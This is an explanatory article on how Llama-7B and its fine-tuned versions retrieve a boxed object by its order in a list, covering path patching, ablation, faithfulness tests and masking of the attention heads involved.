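# How Llama models retrieve an entity's attribute by its order in the text, and what fine-tuning changes

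## The task, the models and the parts of a transformer involved

Entity tracking is the ability to keep hold of which property belongs to which thing in a text. Someone who reads that the keys are in the drawer and the passport is in the suitcase can say, a page later, what the suitcase contains. Large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, can often do the same. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, have tried to find out how. Much of their work uses Llama, a family of models that Meta has published since 2023, and a small exercise known as the box task. A prompt places objects in labelled boxes and then asks for the content of one box:

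> The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, the clock is in Box R, the coat is in Box L, the ring is in Box T, the key is in Box M, the map is in Box D. Box R contains the

The correct next word is "clock". In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama-7B arrives at such answers. On their account, the model works out the position in the list of the statement about Box R, passes that position through four groups of components, and uses it to retrieve the object.

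A model could solve the prompt in several ways, which differ in what information must reach the last token, "the", where the model makes its prediction. It could carry the object, storing "clock" at the label "R" while processing the statement, retrieving it when "R" appears again in the question, and passing it to the last token. It could match the label, passing "R" to the last token and using it there to find the earlier "R". Or it could look up the object by its order, in which case only something like "third" reaches the last token, and the model fetches the third object in the list.

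All of these give "clock", so they can't be distinguished by accuracy on any number of ordinary prompts. The evidence has to come from inside the model.

### Order index and token position

The order index of an entity or statement is its rank in the text (first, second, third). Its token position is its token number, counted from the start of the prompt. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the word "clock" in the prompt above has token position 16 and order index three.

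Filler words can change an object's token position without changing its order index. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) call the order index the ordering ID and use prompts that begin "I will find out that the apple is in Box E". Adding "I will find out that" to the front of the prompt above would move "clock" to token 21, but it would still be the third object. Adding a new statement there, such as "the pen is in Box B", would change both numbers, making "clock" token 23 and the fourth object.

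Without such additions, every statement in the box task takes up seven tokens, so the third object is always at token 16. A model that had only learnt to go to token 16 would therefore look the same as one that goes by order. Prakash and colleagues mostly write of "positional information", which covers both order and token position, and they acknowledge that they could not characterise it precisely.

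Dai and colleagues made a more direct measurement. In the models' hidden states, the vectors that a model holds for each token, they found a direction along which values rise with a box's order index. When they put fillers of different lengths in front of the list, the values still correlated strongly with order index and hardly at all with filler length. They also built prompts with a repeated dummy statement, which adds tokens but no new entity, so that boxes with different order indices fell on the same token position. The values still rose with order index. This is good evidence that the models represent order separately from token position, but an intervention is needed to show whether they use that representation to answer.

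### Hidden states and attention heads

Llama is a transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model table in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32 layers for Llama-7B with 32 attention heads in each, so the model has 1,024 heads. Each token has a hidden state, also called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The final hidden state at the last token determines the probability of each possible next token.

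Multilayer perceptrons and attention heads are the two kinds of component that add to the hidden states. Perceptrons work on one token's hidden state at a time, while attention heads read information at some tokens and write it at another. Every solution to the box task has to move information from the list to the end of the question, so the heads are the natural place to look. Prakash and colleagues searched only the heads and left all the perceptrons in operation.

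A head works in a few steps. Take one at the last token. It multiplies the hidden state there by a matrix of learnt numbers, which gives a query vector q. With two further matrices it computes, for every token j up to that point, a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The better the query fits a key, the more weight that token gets:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, multiplies it by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at the last token. When most of the weight falls on "clock", researchers say the head attends to "clock", and the result it adds is roughly a transformed copy of the hidden state at "clock". Llama also rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on token position,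 so a token's weight can depend on its distance from the last token as well as on its content.

One head can influence a later head either by changing the later head's query or a key, which alters where that head attends, or by changing a value, which alters what it copies. An order index at the last token would have to act through the query, because "third" doesn't name what Box R contains but can direct attention to the third object.

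Each attention head in Llama can read only from its own token and earlier ones. In the box task, the object comes before its box's label, so the hidden state for "clock" cannot contain the label "R", though it can contain the information that the clock is the third object. A head that attends from the last token directly to "clock" must therefore find it by something other than its label. Matching the label can lead a head only to the earlier "R", which would give the right answer only if another head had already copied "clock" there. This does not prove that Llama looks objects up by order, but it makes that method less surprising.

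### Activation patching and mean ablation

Attention weights are easy to inspect. They show where a head gets its information, but not whether the answer depends on that information. Researchers test this by intervening in the computation.

In activation patching, the researchers run the model on two prompts that contain the same seven statements. Suppose one prompt asks about Box R and the other about Box T. The researchers store a chosen head's output during the Box T run. They then run the Box R prompt, replace that head's output with the stored one, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. If the answer shifts from "clock" towards "ring", that head's output helps determine which object the model names.

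We don't yet know what the output contained. It could have been "ring", "T" or "fifth", because asking for a different box changes all three. To tell them apart, the second prompt needs different objects and labels, chosen so that each possibility would lead to a different answer. Path patching is a narrower variant that replaces only what one chosen component passes to another. Prakash and colleagues used it to locate the attention heads they reported.

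Mean ablation removes information instead of importing it from elsewhere. Researchers average a head's output over many prompts and replace the actual output with that average. The average keeps what all box prompts have in common but loses what is specific to one prompt, such as the fact that the question concerns Box R. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, because later layers would receive input unlike anything they normally get.

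If researchers ablate one head and accuracy falls, the model was relying on that head. If accuracy does not fall, they learn less, because another head may supply the same information. They can also ablate all but a chosen few heads and use the remaining accuracy to measure how much of the task those few can do on their own.

### The dataset

The box task comes from Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Their harder version describes the initial contents of the boxes, then gives a series of operations that add, remove or move objects, and the model has to give the final contents. Kim and Schuster tested Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found that only the GPT-3.5 models, whose pretraining had included large amounts of code, could do it. This suggested that training on material unrelated to boxes can affect how well a model keeps track of them.

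Prakash and colleagues kept the seven boxes but dropped the operations, so the contents of the boxes never change. This makes the task narrower than the name "entity tracking" suggests. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, count cases in which no operation affects the box in question as trivial, because the answer can be copied from the initial description. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, call the ability to handle such fixed arrangements binding, a prerequisite of tracking. "Binding" is the better term here, because the experiments on Llama-7B test how a model looks up a fact that the text has stated once, not how it would revise that fact. Llama-7B still gets the answer wrong about a third of the time.

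Each box has a random letter as its label, and each object is a single-token word. Single-token objects let researchers check the model's answer from one prediction and locate the correct answer at one position in the prompt. Picking one of the seven listed objects at random gives an accuracy of 1/7, or about 0.14. A model can score below this chance level because it can predict words that aren't in the list, and a badly damaged model may score close to zero.

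Prakash and colleagues also reversed the word order of the statements. Kim and Schuster wrote "Box F contains the apple". If the question then reads "Box F contains the", it repeats the start of the statement word for word, and a model can answer correctly by finding the longest earlier string that matches the end of the prompt and copying whatever came next, without connecting the box to its content. With "the apple is in Box F", the statement and the question share only the sequence "Box F", which is followed in the list by a comma and then the next object, so the same copying gives the wrong answer.

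Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, took a similar precaution with longer texts about people and places. They gave the model one person and the corresponding city as an example, then asked for someone else's city, because a direct question such as where Jose now lives could let the model match the wording of the context.

### Llama-7B and its three fine-tuned versions

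Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new material. Prakash and colleagues compared a base model, Llama-7B, with three fine-tuned versions of it. Llama-7B has about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta trained it on 1.0 trillion tokens of text (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023).

Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users shared through the site ShareGPT. In *Goat*, Liu and Low (2023) trained Goat-7B to be good at arithmetic, using around a million questions and answers that they generated with a Python script. The questions cover addition and subtraction of numbers with up to 16 digits, along with multiplication and division, and the answers to the harder multiplications and divisions include intermediate steps. None of this material mentions boxes or objects, but the answers begin by restating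 figures from the question, so the training involves a good deal of copying from the right place in a prompt. Any link between this copying and the box task is a guess.

Liu and Low trained Goat-7B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method keeps the original weights fixed and learns corrections to some of the weight matrices. For each such matrix W, the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, B might be 4,000 by 8 and A 8 by 4,000, which leaves 64,000 numbers to learn instead of 16 million. This reduction makes it possible to train Goat-7B on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

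LoRA also restricts the kind of change that training can make, and this creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to compare a model before and after. If Goat-7B turned out to work much like Llama-7B inside, the reason might simply be that LoRA had left little room for anything else. Prakash and colleagues therefore trained a model of their own, FLoat-7B, on the same arithmetic data without LoRA, so that all the weights were free to change. (Dai and colleagues refer to FLoat-7B as a code-tuned model. Prakash and colleagues, who made it, say arithmetic.)

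They gave each model 500 prompts of the box task:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | none | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | fine-tuning | 0.67 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | LoRA | 0.82 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | all weights | 0.82 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1−p)/500), or about 0.02 for each of these figures. Vicuna-7B answered about five more prompts correctly than Llama-7B, a difference well within sampling error, so fine-tuning on conversations brought no measurable gain. The arithmetic models answered about 80 more prompts correctly than the base model, a gap of 0.16. If the results are treated as independent samples, this gap is nearly six times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts.

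The standard error does not cover variation in training. Each row is a single model, and another fine-tuning run on the same data might have ended somewhat higher or lower. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B reached the same accuracy by different training methods, which is some reassurance. It is less obvious why training on arithmetic should help a model find the object in a box. Prakash and colleagues trace the gain mainly to the heads that retrieve the object.

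These are small models built on a base from 2023, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what a current system would score. Dai and colleagues later found the direction that encodes order in Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B too, and studied Llama3-8B-Instruct in their 2026 work. Tang and colleagues returned to prompts in which objects move between boxes, and tested CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

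## Finding the heads by path patching in Llama-7B

A box prompt with seven statements and a question has 54 tokens, including the marker that opens every text. Llama-7B runs each of its 1,024 heads at every token, which makes 55,296 combinations of a head and a token, the total that Prakash and colleagues give in their conference slides. To identify the few that produce the answer, they used path patching, which traces backwards from the model's output, connection by connection, to find the components that the output depends on. The method comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

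### Scoring one connection

Prakash and colleagues paired each original prompt with a noise prompt, which has the same layout but random objects, random labels and a question about a random box. Suppose the original prompt is the one about Box R, with the answer "clock". Testing one connection then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, store the output of every head, and note p_org, the probability of "clock".
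2. Run the model on the noise prompt and store the heads' outputs there too.
3. Pick one head as the sender and a later component as the receiver. Work out what the receiver would get if the sender had produced its output from the noise run and every other head had produced its original output.
4. Finish the original run with this altered input to the receiver, and note p_patch, the new probability of "clock".

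The score of the connection is (p_patch − p_org)/p_org. In a made-up example, if the probability of "clock" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.15/0.60, or −0.25, a loss of a quarter of the original probability. If it rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the score is +0.10, which means the sender was lowering the probability of the right answer. Because the score divides by p_org, a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 also counts as −0.25, so prompts on which the model was unsure weigh as much as prompts on which it was confident.

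Prakash and colleagues used 300 examples and in each round added the connections with the most negative scores. They left out heads with positive scores, so their list contains heads that help, while the full model also contains some that may hurt performance.

A strongly negative score means that the sender passes on prompt-specific information that the answer depends on. The score doesn't identify that information, because the noise prompt changes the objects, the labels and the queried statement at once.

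In the first round, the receiver is the final hidden state at the last token, from which the model computes its prediction. Only heads at the last token write into that hidden state, so only they can affect the prediction directly. Prakash and colleagues named the heads with the lowest scores Group A. These heads attended mainly to the correct object, "clock" in our example. The researchers then searched for the heads with the strongest effect on Group A, which they named Group B, and found Groups C and D in two more rounds. Because the search ran backward from the prediction, information flows from D to A.

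### One prompt through the four groups

In the same numbering as before, "clock" is token 16 and the label "R" in its statement is token 20. The "R" in the question is token 51, and the final "the" is token 53.

The structure reader heads (Group D) act at token 20, the label. They attend to tokens in the same statement, "the clock is in Box R", and add information from those tokens to the label's hidden state.

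The position detector heads (Group C) act at token 51 and attend back to the earlier mention of the same label at token 20. The structure readers' output at token 20 enters the value vectors there, so the detectors can carry it to token 51. This kind of link is called V-composition.

At token 53, the position transmitter heads (Group B) attend to the "R" in the question and bring the detectors' output to the last token, again through V-composition.

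The value fetcher heads (Group A) also act at the last token, token 53, but the transmitters influence them differently, by changing their queries (Q-composition). With these changed queries, the value fetchers attend to token 16 and copy "clock" from there into the last token's hidden state.

So "clock" moves directly from its own token to the end of the prompt, without passing through the two labels. The path patching suggests that the information passed along the chain of labels directs the value fetchers' attention to the object, which they then read from its own token. Later experiments indicate that this information is mostly about position. Prakash and colleagues see a parallel in the work of Lieberum and colleagues (2023) on multiple-choice questions in the language model Chinchilla. There, the heads that directly affected the prediction attended to the label of the correct option,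 which was the token the model had to output, rather than to the option's content.

The chain simplifies what happens in the model, where the structure readers are only one of several sources of input to the position detectors. Prakash and colleagues list each head's layer and number, both counted from zero, and a head can only use what earlier layers have written. The earliest structure readers are in layer 8. Eight of the 20 position detectors in the final circuit are in layers 1 to 8, so they cannot receive anything from the structure readers. Whatever these eight bring to the question's label must come from what other components have left in the hidden state at the earlier label.

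Path patching also tests only one link of the chain at a time. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which presents a rival method for tracing complete routes from input to output, argues that existing path patching alters every route that shares a connection. By that argument, patching a transmitter's effect on the value fetchers in the box task changes everything the transmitter passes on, whether it came from the structure readers through the detectors or from somewhere else. Each group could therefore affect the next without any single piece of information travelling all the way from the structure readers to the value fetchers.

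### Attention knockout

Prakash and colleagues checked the main links with a second method, attention knockout, adapted from Geva and colleagues (2023). This method stops the heads at one token from attending to another. They first blocked attention in all 32 layers, which cuts every direct connection between the two tokens, and then unblocked one layer after another. Accuracy recovers at the layers where the model moves the information needed for the answer.

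The last token depended on the label in the question, through heads in the earlier layers, and on the correct object, through heads in the later layers. Blocking its access to a randomly chosen earlier token had no effect. The label in the question depended on the earlier mention of the same label, again in early layers.

This is good evidence that the object comes straight from its own token. If the chain of labels had delivered "clock" to the end of the prompt, the model could have answered without attending from token 53 to token 16, and the block would have had little effect. Knockout blocks all the heads in a layer together, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of heads, but it also can't confirm which heads are responsible. Prakash and colleagues did not use it on the first link, in which the structure readers collect information from their own statement, so the evidence for that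 link comes from path patching and from where the heads attend.

### From 90 heads to 72

Path patching ranks the heads but doesn't determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues chose 90, then used a minimality test to remove those that contribute little.

Taking out one head at a time would be a poor test. With 50 value fetchers doing similar work, the other 49 can make up for the loss of almost any one of them, and each would look dispensable. Removing the whole group first and then asking what a single head can do alone would fail too, because accuracy would collapse and no one head could restore it. Prakash and colleagues therefore tested each head v after removing a set K of its colleagues, at most 30% of the group, choosing those whose absence made v matter most. Writing F for accuracy on 500 examples, they computed

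(F(circuit without K) − F(circuit without K and v)) / F(circuit without K and v)

and dropped v if the result was below 1%. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the circuit without K scores 0.50. If removing v as well brings it down to 0.48, the result is about 4% and v stays. If accuracy only falls to 0.498, the result is 0.4% and v goes.

| Group | Token where it acts | Heads chosen | After pruning | Layers |
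|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, value fetchers | last token | 50 | 40 | 14–29 |
| B, position transmitters | last token | 10 | 7 | 11–19 |
| C, position detectors | label in the question | 25 | 20 | 1–13 |
| D, structure readers | same label in the list | 5 | 5 | 8–12 |
| Total | | 90 | 72 | |

The exact number of heads, 72, deserves little weight. At an accuracy of 0.50, the 1% threshold corresponds to two or three prompts out of 500, so the search would probably have kept a slightly different set of heads with another sample of prompts. The conference slides give 75. Prakash and colleagues have published their path-patching script, so others could repeat the search with a different cut-off.

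The total also counts some heads more than once. Head 23 in layer 11 (L11H23) is in Groups B, C and D, L12H23 is in B and D, and L13H0 and L13H14 are in B and C. That leaves 67 different heads, about 6.5% of the 1,024 in the model. A head can have several roles because it applies the same learnt matrices at every token but finds different things to attend to at each. Going by its groups, L11H23 collects information from the statement at the earlier "R", attends to that "R" at the question's label, and attends to the question's label at the last token. All of this happens within one layer, so the head cannot use its own output from another token, and other heads must connect the steps.

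### How well the 72 heads do alone

To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated all the heads outside it and measured how often Llama-7B still gave the right answer. The circuit's accuracy was 0.66, the same as the full model's, so its faithfulness, the ratio of the two, was 1.00. They also built ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token, and these had an average accuracy of 0.00.

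The comparison with random circuits shows that not just any 72 heads would work, but it is an easy test to pass. A random draw will almost certainly miss most of the heads that fetch the object, and without them the model gives the right object less often than if it guessed among the seven. A harder test would compare the circuit with similar ones, such as the same heads acting at the wrong tokens.

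The circuit and the full model each answer about 330 of the 500 prompts correctly, but these could be partly different prompts. The circuit could also reach a faithfulness of 1.00 while missing useful heads, if the ablation removes harmful heads at the same time. Faithfulness can even exceed 1.00. When Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B with only a larger set of 175 heads, identified in the arithmetic model Goat-7B, its accuracy rose to 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the intact model. They suspect that some of the ablated heads normally suppress the correct object.

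The score could also depend on how the test removes the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, went back to the GPT-2 circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*. The original test had found that this circuit recovered 87% of the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Miller and colleagues left the circuit alone and varied the ablation:

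- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher percentages.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average, gave lower ones.
- Ablating heads at every token, instead of sparing them at the tokens that the circuit specifies, lowered the result again.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below zero. Averaging over prompts before taking the percentage gave lower scores than averaging afterwards. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit could match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts.

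Miller and colleagues did not test the Llama-7B circuit. Its score may be steadier, because accuracy on a single prompt is either zero or one and can't produce the extreme values that a ratio of small differences can. But their argument that a circuit described by its connections should be tested by ablating connections applies directly here. Prakash and colleagues describe their circuit as four groups of heads with specific links, but their faithfulness test keeps the 72 heads and lets them influence one another in any way the model allows. A score of 1.00 therefore supports the list of heads, while the evidence for the links comes from path patching and attention knockout.

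Some later work defines faithfulness differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also mean-ablates everything outside the circuit, but subtracts a baseline m(∅), the performance that remains when every component is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

Without the subtraction, a circuit can get credit for answers that the model would have given anyway. Subtracting the baseline would hardly change the result in Llama-7B. The random circuits suggest that the baseline accuracy is close to zero, and since the circuit and the full model have the same accuracy, the ratio is 1.00 whatever the baseline.

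### Completeness and backup heads

Faithfulness measures whether the 72 heads are enough, but not whether the full model also relies on others. Prakash and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the full model and from the circuit. If the circuit contains every head that matters, the two should have nearly the same accuracy after the removal.

| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit alone | Difference |
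|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Value fetchers (A) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Position transmitters (B) | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Position detectors (C) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Structure readers (D) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The full model depends most on the position detectors and gets almost nothing right without them. It keeps some accuracy without the value fetchers or the transmitters, while the circuit drops to practically zero, so heads outside the circuit must be able to do part of the same work. When Prakash and colleagues removed randomly drawn sets of circuit heads, the full model averaged 0.11 and the circuit 0.00. They conclude that the circuit is "not perfectly complete".

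As a group, the structure readers matter least. The full model loses only 0.08 when they are removed, which fits the finding that many of the detectors cannot depend on them. But there are only five of them, and the loss per head removed is about 0.016, compared with 0.012 for the value fetchers, 0.03 for the detectors and 0.06 for the transmitters. These averages are crude because the losses from several heads don't simply add up, but the seven transmitters do look like the bottleneck.

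The remaining accuracy may come from heads that contribute in normal operation but that the search missed, or from backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copied the right name to the output only after the researchers had ablated the heads that normally do so. Prakash and colleagues mention backup heads as a possible cause in Llama-7B but do not establish that the model has any.

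Path patching would tend to miss a backup head. The method changes one sender and holds the other heads at their original outputs, so the regular heads keep working and the backup doesn't become active. Leaving such a head out of the circuit is defensible, since the intact model doesn't use it. Telling the two explanations apart would require identifying the heads that keep accuracy at 0.19 without the value fetchers, and checking whether they already copy the object when nothing is ablated.

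*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses "completeness" for a different test, which removes the circuit from the model and checks whether performance falls as low as it does when everything is ablated. The Llama-7B circuit would probably do well on this test, because removing the position detectors alone reduces performance to 0.04. The test is more lenient for any circuit that works as a chain, since breaking one link can be enough to pass. The finding that the Llama-7B circuit is incomplete is based on the stricter definition.

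### What ablation leaves in place

Like mean ablation, patching from a noise prompt with the same layout preserves whatever the prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation therefore determines part of the task the circuit has to perform. If the average box prompt leads the model to predict an object's name next, the ablated heads still carry that information, and the 72 heads only have to determine which object it is.

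The box prompts also share their spacing, with the third object always at token 16. Suppose a head running at "clock" marks it as the third object. It would write the same mark at token 16 of the noise prompt, so patching it would change nothing and the head would score zero. Averaging the head's output at each token position would preserve the mark too. Yet the value fetchers may depend on this mark, because a query for "third" can find "clock" only if something about that token matches. (Llama's rotation of queries and keys by token position could also produce the match, without an extra head.) All the links in the circuit run through values or queries and none through the keys at the object, which may reflect the prompts rather than the model.

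Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a case where the true mechanism is known. They used a tiny transformer that computes, at each token, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. Its weights come from a compiled program instead of training, so the researchers knew which connections it uses. One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens. When the researchers replaced activations with those from another input, this connection appeared unnecessary, because the positions were the same in both inputs. When they set activations to zero, it turned out to be essential. The two methods test different things, and which result is right depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

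This does matter for a claim about retrieval by order. Prompts with statements of varying length would help, because the third object would no longer always appear at the same token position, and an average over token 16 would mix objects from different places in the order.

The same problem may affect the structure readers. They may, for example, mark the label at token 20 as belonging to the third statement. Because the question comes later, they would do this in every prompt, whichever box it asks about. Replacing their output with the average for token 20 would then leave the mark intact, and removing them would seem harmless. If the average is instead taken over the queried label of each prompt, which may be in any of the seven statements, it blurs the mark. Prakash and colleagues don't specify in the paper which average they used, so these heads could matter more than the small loss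 from removing Group D suggests.

The search also left out the multilayer perceptrons. These cannot move information between tokens, so they cannot carry it from "clock" to the end of the prompt. But the circuit with an accuracy of 0.66 includes the perceptrons of all 32 layers, running at every token, along with its 72 heads. The perceptrons may well do some of the computation, such as converting the information the structure readers collect into a form that the value fetchers' queries can use. A search of attention heads alone cannot detect this.

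## Testing what each group of heads carries

Path patching showed which heads the answer depends on, but not whether a transmitter carries the label "R" or "third" to the last token. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a pair of prompts for which "R" and "third" lead to different answers.

Prakash and colleagues wrote such pairs and used them with desiderata-based component masking, a method from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* by Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023). A desideratum is a requirement that the heads should meet, expressed as a large set of triples, each with an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a predicted answer. The researchers patch the outputs of some heads from the alternate prompt into a run on the original prompt and check whether the model now gives the predicted answer. If it does, those heads probably carry the kind of information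 the desideratum describes.

### The object, label and position tests

Prakash and colleagues defined three desiderata, one for each thing a head might carry, and illustrated them with lists of three boxes. With other objects and labels than theirs, an original prompt would be:

> The fork is in Box H, the shoe is in Box J, the drum is in Box P. Box H contains the

The correct answer is "fork". The alternate prompt has different objects and labels:

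> The bell is in Box A, the rope is in Box S, the vase is in Box W. Box S contains the

In the object test, the alternate prompt asks about Box S, as it does here. Heads that carry the object would bring "rope" into the original run, so the predicted answer is "rope".

In the label test, the alternate prompt keeps its list, but its question is about Box J. Heads that carry the label would bring in "J", and the model would then look up Box J in the original list and answer "shoe".

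In the position test, the alternate prompt asks about Box W, which is in the third statement. Heads that carry the order index would supply "third", and the third object in the original list is the drum.

The table gives the answer that each hypothesis predicts, with the one that counts as a success in bold.

| Test | Box in the alternate question | Heads carry the object | Heads carry the label | Heads carry the order index | Heads carry none of these |
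|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | S | **rope** | no prediction | shoe | fork |
| Label | J | no prediction | **shoe** | no prediction | fork |
| Position | W | vase | no prediction | **drum** | fork |

The model is unlikely to give the predicted answers by accident. "Rope" doesn't occur in the original prompt, so the model can only have got it from the patched heads. "Drum" doesn't occur in the alternate prompt, so the patched heads can't have supplied the word itself and must have directed the model to it in the original list.

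The object and position tests use the same kind of prompt pair and differ only in which answer counts. The first pair, for example, could serve as a position test with "shoe" as the predicted answer. A group of heads that scores high on one test must therefore score low on the other.

In the label test, the alternate list contains no Box J, so the question about it has no right answer. This isolates the label well, because the heads have no object or order index to carry. But this situation never arises in the ordinary task, where the position detectors normally attend to the earlier mention of the label. The test would therefore miss any heads that pass on a label only once the model has found a match for it.

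### Learning which heads to patch

The researchers still have to decide which heads to patch. They can't test every combination, because the 40 value fetchers alone have 2⁴⁰ subsets, about a trillion. Patching heads one at a time is quick but, like removing them one at a time, underestimates the importance of heads that do similar work.

Davies and colleagues let gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the model itself, make the choice. Each head i gets a number Wᵢ between 0 and 1, and during the run on the original prompt its output becomes

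Wᵢ · v + (1 − Wᵢ) · v_alt

where v is the output that the head computes in this run and v_alt is its output on the alternate prompt. At Wᵢ = 1 the head works as usual. At Wᵢ = 0 the alternate output replaces its own completely. Training adjusts these numbers, which together form the mask, and leaves the model's weights alone. Afterwards the researchers round every number to 0 or 1. Davies and colleagues found that the rounding typically made little difference.

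They first tried the method on Llama-13B, a larger model from the same family. Their prompts gave values to two variables, x and y, and asked for the result of an addition or subtraction. They searched 1,640 attention heads and perceptrons for the components that copy the value of x to the last token before the model does any arithmetic with it.

Davies and colleagues set two requirements for components that carry the value of x. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that x is 52 and y is 21, so x + y is 73. If the alternate prompt sets x to 35, patching these components should change the answer to 56. If the alternate prompt instead keeps both values but asks for x − y, the answer should stay 73 after patching, because x is still 52. They judged the answers by their first digit.

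| Components patched | Answer follows the new x | Answer unaffected by the new operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% |
| Ten, chosen by the first requirement only | 93% | 11% |
| Ten, chosen by both requirements | 84% | 82% |

With both requirements, the mask selected nine heads, all in the middle layers, and one perceptron. The same ten components also worked for multiplication, which the mask had not been trained on, with scores of 84% and 91%.

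With only the first requirement, the mask selected ten perceptrons, nearly all in late layers. Davies and colleagues think these write the finished result of the calculation. Copying a finished result from another run changes the answer, so these perceptrons satisfy the first requirement even though they play no part in fetching x. A test that requires only a changed answer can therefore select components that act later than the ones researchers want.

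Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of their tests and had no counterpart to the second requirement. The position test partly protects against the same mistake, because a head that only wrote out the alternate run's answer would produce "vase" instead of "drum". The object test offers no such protection, since any head that writes out the alternate answer will pass. This hardly matters for the value fetchers, because path patching suggests that they do write the object into the last token's hidden state.

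For the box task, the training minimised the loss

L = −logit_target + λ Σᵢ (1 − Wᵢ)

Here logit_target is the model's raw score for the predicted answer, before conversion to a probability. The first term falls as this score rises. In the second term, each head contributes 0 if the mask leaves it unpatched and 1 if the mask patches it fully, so the sum is roughly the number of patched heads. The constant λ is the penalty for patching one more head. Without it, the mask could include heads that have no effect. Prakash and colleagues set λ to 0.01, used 1,000 synthetic examples, and confined each search to the heads of one group.

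Including a head in the mask outweighs the penalty for doing so if patching that head raises the predicted answer's score by more than 0.01. An increase of 0.01 raises the answer's odds against any word whose score stays the same by about 1%. A head's place in the mask therefore shows only that it helps at least slightly.

The loss also doesn't include the other words' scores. A mask could lower the loss by raising the score of "drum" from far below that of "fork" to just below it, without changing the model's answer. Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the difference between the scores of the original and alternate answers. Prakash and colleagues instead needed a second step, in which they patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and counted how often the model gave the predicted answer. They repeated this with ten different samples.

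### Which groups responded

| Group | Test it responded to | Heads in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| A, value fetchers | object | 40 of 40 |
| B, position transmitters | position | 5 of 7 |
| C, position detectors | position | 14 of 20 |
| D, structure readers | none | – |

When Prakash and colleagues patched the value fetcher heads, this mainly changed which object the model named. Patching the detectors and transmitters mainly changed which place in the list the model took the object from. None of the four groups responded mainly to the label test.

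This is the first evidence in Llama-7B that favours one of the possible solutions over the others. The detectors responded to the position test, which fits the attention knockout results, where the last token needed direct access to the object's own token. If the label in the question had picked up the object itself and sent it on, the detectors should have responded to the object test instead. If the model had matched labels at the last token, the transmitters would have had to carry "R" there, and patching them should have produced the answer to the label test.

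The masks leave out two transmitters and six detectors that had all survived the minimality test. These heads may carry something else that helps with the answer, or they may carry the order index too but add less than 0.01 to the score once the mask has patched the others. The two procedures also test different properties. A head that supplies the same signal on every prompt can be useful to the circuit, but patching it from one prompt to another changes nothing.

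Tang and colleagues also found a similar division of labour among four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B. They applied masking on a finer scale, to directions in the hidden state instead of to heads. They made alternate prompts by shuffling the statements and replacing the objects, then copied parts of the last token's hidden state from the alternate run into the original run. When they did this in the middle layers, the model named the objects in the places that the alternate question pointed to. Copying a limited set of directions had nearly the same effect as copying the whole hidden state, so the information about order seems to occupy only part of it.

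### The structure readers

The structure readers responded to none of the three tests. Prakash and colleagues say in their conference slides that the group's function remains a mystery. They named these heads for their attention pattern, because the heads attend mainly to tokens within the same statement.

A head's attention pattern is a weak basis for naming it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives an example from smaller models, using prompts that name two people and their cities and then ask where one of them lives. In Pythia 1B, the five heads that ranked highest in a screen for this binding task attended to the right city with weights of about 0.30 to 0.40, but they attended to the wrong city almost as much. They mainly act as attention sinks, which direct attention to the marker at the start of the text, so naming them after their attention to the city would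 have missed their main function. Pythia 1B names the right city only 49% of the time, however, so it may not have had proper binding heads for the screen to find.

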